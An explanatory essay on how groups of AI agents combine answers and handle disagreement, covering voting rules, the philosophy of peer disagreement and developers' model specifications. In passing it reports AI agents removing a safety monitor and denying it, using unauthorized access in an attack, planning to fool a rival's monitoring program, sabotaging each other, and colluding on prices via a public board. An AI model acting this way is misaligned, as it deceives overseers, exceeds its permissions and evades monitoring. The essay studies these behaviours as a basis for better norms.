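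He and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to make this decision, using past questions with known answers. The model uses 22 features of a discussion to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and overturns the vote only when that probability exceeds a threshold. The features include how many endorsements each side received, whether the minority kept its position and offered new arguments, and whether anyone switched without giving a substantive reason. GPT-4o supplies some of them by rating the reasoning without access to the right answer.

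This rule overturned 39 majority answers correctly and 9 incorrectly, which raised accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 1.7 points. All 11 of its changes on school mathematics were right, compared with 3 out of 5 on common-sense questions. A missed calculation step is presumably easier to spot in a discussion than a poor judgment about which answer is more plausible.

Part of the gain may be luck, because He and colleagues chose each question set's threshold using the same results they then reported. With the best single threshold for all sets, the gain was 1.1 points. The rule also works only if a minority still disagrees at the end. In the first run of the database case, both agents with the right answer had given in, so the rule would not have changed the final answer.

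### Choosing how to combine answers

Each way of combining answers relies on some kind of information that a group may not have.

| Rule | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Answers that can match exactly, and errors that differ between agents | Most agents make the same mistake |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Confidence that reflects accuracy | Agents are just as sure when they are wrong |
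| Judge | A judge better than the group at recognizing right answers | The judge shares the group's blind spots or favors a persuasive style |
| "Surprisingly popular" answer | Each agent's prediction of how the others will answer | Agents with the right answer don't expect others to get it wrong |
| External check | A test that doesn't depend on the agents' opinions | The test misses the error, or no test exists |

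Groups can also require everyone to agree. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2% over other decision rules, while requiring consensus improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8%. The best rule may therefore depend on the type of task.

For voters with independent errors choosing between two answers, the ideal weight for a voter who is right with probability $p$ is

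$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This gives the 90% model in the earlier example a weight of 2.20 and each 70% model 0.85. The 90% model outweighs the other two combined, so the group always follows it and is right 90% of the time instead of 86.8%. In practice, someone has to estimate these probabilities. The debates in *More Debate, Same Evidence* showed that the agents' own confidence is a poor substitute.

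*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a test in which confidence-weighted voting did slightly better than an ordinary vote, but only after the researchers adjusted the agents' stated confidence to be more realistic. Even accurate weights can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares. When Kohli weighted nine judges by their measured accuracy, the panel improved from 72.0% to 72.2%.

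Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 to deal with shared mistakes in human crowds. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. The idea is that people who know the truth often also know the popular mistake, while people who make the mistake don't expect many to disagree.

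In the database case, suppose Agents 3, 4 and 5 answer Wednesday and predict that 90% of the group will do the same. Agents 1 and 2 answer Monday but predict that 70% will choose Wednesday because it is tempting. The average prediction for Wednesday is 82%, but only 60% choose it, so the rule picks Monday even though Monday lost the vote. If Agents 1 and 2 instead find Monday obvious and predict that only 10% will choose Wednesday, the average prediction falls to 58%. Wednesday is then slightly more popular than predicted, so the rule picks Wednesday, which is wrong. The rule therefore needs agents that can predict each other's mistakes, which may be hard for an agent that can't identify the models the others run on.

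An external check can work without a majority, reliable confidence or a good judge. The firm could restore Wednesday's version on a spare machine and look for a record that changed on Tuesday. One agent with the right answer would be enough if it got the firm to run that test. But the firm would have to choose the test well, because checking only whether Wednesday's file opens would support the three agents who are wrong.

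## Which norms of disagreement training should instil

When no test can settle a question, an agent has to decide how much weight to give a colleague's conflicting answer. Philosophers and economists worked on this problem long before language models existed, usually by imagining two people who are equally able and equally well informed.

### What an agent owes another's opinion

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two ideally rational agents who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree about the probability of a claim $A$ if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the agents have seen different evidence and don't share it.

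The proof is short. Let $M$ be the smallest set of possible situations that, as a matter of common knowledge, contains the real one. The first agent's evidence divides $M$ into pieces, one for each thing it might have observed. Since its probability $q_1$ is common knowledge, it must assign $q_1$ to the claim in every piece, so the probability of the claim over the whole of $M$ is also $q_1$. The same reasoning applies to the second agent and its probability $q_2$, which gives

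$$q_1 = P(A \mid M) = q_2.$$

Agreement of this kind can leave evidence unused. Suppose two agents each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and must estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever it saw, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other. If either had said how its coin landed, the other would have known whether the coins matched.

Copies of one model probably come closer than people do to the shared starting point Aumann assumes, but unlike his agents, they make mistakes in reasoning. Ideal agents that had read the same backup schedule would all pick Monday without discussing it. The disagreement in the database case therefore shows that at least one agent has made a mistake, but not which one.

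The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen, in separate papers from 2007, argued that equals who disagree should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. In Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If their records at mental arithmetic are equally good, neither has much reason to trust their own figure over the other's. Before doing the sum, each would have granted that if their answers differed, either was equally likely to be wrong, and actually getting different answers doesn't change that.

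Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference can make the evidence irrelevant. If Agent 1 is 90% sure of Monday because it reasoned correctly, and Agent 3 is 90% sure of Wednesday because it overlooked something, both end up at 50%, whatever the backup schedule contained. Kelly argued in 2005 that someone who has read the evidence correctly may stand by that reading. In 2010 he gave opinions more weight. On this later view, both agents should move, but Agent 3 should move further, and the opinions of enough independent peers could outweigh the original evidence.

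The trouble with this advice is that Agent 3 also believes it has read the evidence correctly. Kelly can reply that a standard may be right even if people who fall short of it can't tell that they do, but a developer who trains agents needs a standard that changes what Agent 3 does.

A simple case shows how much depends on where the opposing opinions came from. An agent that is right 70% of the time answers yes to a yes/no question, with nothing to favor either answer in advance. Two equally reliable opponents answer no. If all three err independently, the odds in favor of yes are

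$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{3}{7},$$

so the agent's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If one opponent merely copied the other, one of the last two fractions drops out, the odds are even, and the chance is 50%. If there is a probability $c$ that the second opponent copied the first, the chance is

$$\frac{0.3+0.7c}{1+c},$$

or about 43% when $c$ is one half.

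Suspicions of copying can therefore bring the agent back to even odds but never above them. To get above them, it needs evidence besides the count. Suppose it notices that neither opponent has answered its main argument, and that opponents are three times as likely to leave it unanswered when they are wrong as when they are right. That triples the odds, raising the agent's chance of being right to 56% if the opponents are independent and 75% if one copied the other. The factor of three is invented, and an agent would have to estimate it without much help, but an argument could outweigh a majority in this way without the agent ignoring the majority.

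What an agent should believe can also differ from what it should tell the group. If its own work points to yes but two independent colleagues answer no, the agent should think no is more likely. But if it answers only "no", the next agent to read the discussion sees three votes for no and cannot tell that one reading of the evidence pointed to yes. The agent could instead report that its own work points to yes and that, given its colleagues' answers, it puts no at 70%. It would then follow Elga's advice about what to believe and still share its dissent with the group.

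### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their models to behave. Most of the documents' guidance on disagreement is about disagreeing with people, and only part of it applies to other agents.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (Anthropic, January 2026), distinguishes Claude's "principals" from everyone else it deals with. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and their users. Claude acts on their behalf and should give weight to their instructions. It should be courteous to an agent that is not a principal, but it need not follow that agent's instructions and may treat the agent with suspicion if it shows ill intent. Claude should also refuse to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in undermining human oversight.

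Claude should apply the same standard of honesty to everyone it deals with. It should almost never lie to anyone or try to mislead them, but it may keep its opinions to itself. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object and should then do it the user's way. If it declines part of a task, it should be a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping with that part, instead of quietly doing the work badly.

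OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which calls the model GPT. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". GPT should point out consequences the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz also describes new guidance to flag disagreements with decisions and not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should also make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

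OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority that determines which one applies. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version of the Model Spec.

Ranking whose instructions take priority does not settle disagreements about facts. An agent may have to use the programming language its user chooses, but it doesn't have to agree with anyone about whether Wednesday's copy contains Tuesday's changes. If a manager agent tells Agent 1 to restore Wednesday's copy, Agent 1 might have to comply, but it should still report that the restored data will be missing Tuesday's changes.

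Publishing a norm also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about behavior and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version of its Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are overall rates, and compliance could be much lower in discussions between agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

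### Norms for reaching a view

An agent that answers before looking at other agents' answers gives the group its own reading of the evidence. Many deliberations already enforce this with a private first round, and an agent trained in the habit would do it even without one. But answering first makes models that tend strongly to stick with their first answer, such as GPT-4.1, harder to correct.

Copies of the same model may not give independent answers even when they answer separately, either. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model came online together to make a game, and 18 of them named their branch of the shared code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents were free to write a story about anything, and several titled their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A repeated title does no harm, but agents this similar could easily give the same wrong answer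 too.

That is a reason for agents to count independent sources instead of how many agents agree. In the yes/no case, doing so raised the agent's chance of being right from 30% to 50%. Anthropic reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting".

But an agent usually can't see whether its colleagues run on the same model, read the same file or copied each other. It might also learn to stubbornly dismiss every majority as mere repetition. In the yes/no case, even certainty that the others copied only brings the odds back to even, which limits how far an agent should discount a majority. Developers could make the norm easier to follow by labeling each message with the model that wrote it and the sources that agent had read. Without such labels, training might teach agents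 to discount majorities by some average amount, which would be too much in some groups and too little in others.

Agents could also state what would change their minds. Agent 3 might write that it would stop arguing for Wednesday if Wednesday's copy lacked Tuesday's changes. The group could then check for those changes, and Agent 3 would find it harder to answer the next objection by saying it was now certain.

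The evidence for this norm is thin. In the nearest tests, Hao and colleagues and Basta and colleagues told agents to yield only for good reasons. This didn't reliably make the agents better at choosing when to yield, but neither instruction asked them to name a condition in advance. An agent might also name a condition that nobody can meet, or ignore the condition once somebody meets it. Researchers could test whether the condition matters by supplying the named evidence in some runs and equally long but irrelevant evidence in others. If the agent revises equally often in both, the condition it named doesn't predict when it will revise.

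### Norms for speaking and acting

The norm that agents should volunteer facts only they hold has much better support. Li and colleagues' hidden-profile groups nearly always succeeded once every agent had to share all its facts at the start. The coin example shows why even perfect reasoners need to share their facts and not just their conclusions. Claude's constitution already includes a version of this norm for users, since it says Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one.

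An agent that followed the norm literally would flood other agents with details or disclose things it should keep private. For example, an agent that books appointments for one patient shouldn't pass that patient's history to every other agent at the clinic. It could say only that the patient needs to be seen today and that staff can confirm this. A dishonest agent can also claim to know something the others don't, so any agent that volunteers a decisive fact should attach the source where possible.

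Open objection matters because a group can't respond to a doubt it never hears. A recorded objection is also useful after the vote is lost, because a person reviewing the decision can see that someone doubted it and why. However, when Mansuri and colleagues made agents state their private answers publicly, only one of four models clearly benefited. Much of an objection's value presumably comes from the reasons given for it, which a bare "I disagree" doesn't supply.

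Objecting also differs from refusing, because an agent can object and then carry on. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent declined on ethical grounds to delete systems but kept using access it had no right to. Developers who train agents to object should therefore check what the agents do next. Carrying on after an objection is usually correct when the dispute is over a user's preference, but carrying on with an attack on another company is misconduct even if the agent objected first.

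An agent doesn't need to know who is right to follow a rule against interfering with agents it disagrees with. In Anthropic's conflict over the shared program, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The rule would have forbidden this, however sure the agent was that its own version should win. It also protects the group when an agent is confident but wrong, which a rule about weighing evidence can't guarantee.

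The word "never" needs some care, because agents sometimes ought to stop each other. A safety lead that rewrites a colleague's dangerous code is doing its job, and so is an agent that vetoes sending an email to a real person from a stolen account. Presumably an agent may take such actions when someone with authority has permitted them, but may not grant itself permission. Refusing to take part should always be permitted. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Spec has two new passages that bear on this: GPT shouldn't use another agent to do what it may not do itself, and it should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation.

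Training that rewards only the group's result could erode the rule, because interference often paid off in Paliskara and colleagues' computing teams.

When orders conflict, the agents can take the conflict to a person. OpenAI's chain of command can settle a conflict between a developer and a user, because one outranks the other, but not one between two users of equal rank who ask for the same program in different languages. The agents in Anthropic's test often thought of asking a person, but only after they had sabotaged each other's work.

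Asking takes time, and agents that ask about everything are of little use. Askell and colleagues list checking in more often than a simple task requires as one way Claude can be overcautious. An agent could limit the delay by pausing only the disputed step, keeping both versions of the work intact and continuing with everything else. The agent also needs somebody to ask, and agents from two companies may have no common superior. Each then has to go back to its own user, and the users have to talk to each other.

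### One disposition, different roles, or a better procedure

People who accept most of these norms can still disagree about where to implement them. A developer could train one balanced disposition into every agent, give agents different roles, or leave the agents simple and build the norms into the procedure they follow.

The argument for training a disposition is that an agent takes it everywhere. Nobody designed a procedure for the 1,200 OpenAI agents that found each other on a secret message board, and agents from different companies may share no procedure. With persuasion-balanced training, models can also learn to keep right answers while remaining open to correction, at least on trivia.

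It is less clear how to teach such a disposition. Askell and colleagues generally favor cultivating judgment over imposing rules, partly because training a model on a narrow behavior can change its broader idea of what it is. For example, they suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. By analogy, a model trained to object at every opportunity might learn that it is an opponent. They accept firm rules where errors are severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Sabotage meets these conditions, so a firm rule against it makes sense, but deciding when to yield on a question of fact depends much more on judgment.

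Models need good examples to learn judgment. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Training examples about disagreement could have the same problem. A model can score well by always holding out if it practices only against foolish majorities, or by always giving in if it practices only against expert ones.

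Agents that have been taught a good disposition still share the same blind spots. If five copies all find "take the newest copy that opens" convincing, they will all weigh the evidence fairly and conclude that it favors Wednesday. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, Anthropic's agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment.

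Roles could break up this uniformity. A critic can look for faults while a builder builds, and neither has to judge when to switch. But a title alone may do very little. Anthropic told some swarms of game-building agents just to form teams, told others which teams to form, such as programming and play testing, and put others under a chief executive agent. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. This is weak evidence about dissent, since none of the roles involved opposing anyone. Still, the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams did help, and that agent was responsible for the finished program and allowed to change it.

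The particular danger with a trained dissenter is that it will only perform dissent. Nemeth found that people think less broadly in response to a devil's advocate than to a sincere opponent, and a performed objection also carries less information. Suppose a group is wrong on 20% of questions. If a dissenter objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the chance that the group is wrong, given an objection, is

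$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1}=0.6.$$

If the dissenter objects to 90% of all answers, right or wrong, the chance stays at 20%. The group would learn nothing from the fact that it objected and would be better off ignoring the dissenter.

An agent that performs disagreement may still make a good argument, so it can be useful where its colleagues can check what it says. In code review, for example, a test can show whether an alleged bug is real. But on a question of judgment, a fluent objection to a correct answer may do harm, as Smit et al. found when a debater contradicted good first answers.

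Developers could test whether a dissenter is merely performing disagreement by comparing how often it objects to answers known to be right and to answers known to be wrong. They could also show it proof that the group is right and see whether it withdraws its objection. Training that rewards objections for being frequent or forceful is likely to produce performed disagreement. Rewarding both justified objections and justified withdrawals would help, but it would also make the dissenter much more like an agent with a balanced disposition.

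Supporters of procedure can point out, as Anthropic does, that institutions such as courts and peer review work without improving anyone's judgment. Procedures are also easy to inspect, and a private first round works even with an agent that would otherwise give in to the first speaker.

Anthropic's search for software flaws is an example of a useful procedure, combining a shared forum, peer review and an arbiter. The group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in parts of the software that the independent agents had not searched. In the parts that both searched, the two methods did about equally well per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of peer review, and software flaws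 suit an arbiter because it can often check whether a flaw is real.

Agents can also get around a procedure. In a pricing game, agents that could message each other privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Restricting which agents can talk to each other may therefore not be enough to stop them from coordinating.

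Lacking a procedure for coordination can also cause problems. Agents that had no means of coordinating their use of a shared job queue sent requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The agents weren't hostile to each other, and being more willing to yield in conversation wouldn't have helped, because they weren't talking to each other.

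Most of the candidate norms need something from training and something from the system around the agents.

| Norm | What training can supply | What the system has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before looking | Effort on a first answer, and readiness to drop it later | A private round |
| Count independent sources | Discounting of repeated opinions | Labels for models and sources |
| Say what would change your mind | Revision when the condition is met | A way to check the condition |
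| Volunteer facts only you hold | Recognition of which facts matter | Notice that others have read different files, and limits on private data |
| Object on the record | Objections that track errors | A record that someone reads |
| Don't interfere | Restraint when confident | Permissions that make sabotage difficult |
| Take conflicting orders to a person | Recognition that the orders conflict | A person who can answer and has the authority to decide |

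Experiments could partly settle how much should be left to training rather than to the discussion procedure. Researchers could take the same model with and without balanced training, and run each version through an ordinary discussion and through one with private first answers and compulsory sharing of facts. If the training added little under the second procedure, agents without it would be good enough for teams whose developer controls the whole system. The training might still matter for agents that interact with agents from outside their own system, which researchers could test with a third arrangement in which half the agents ignore the procedure.
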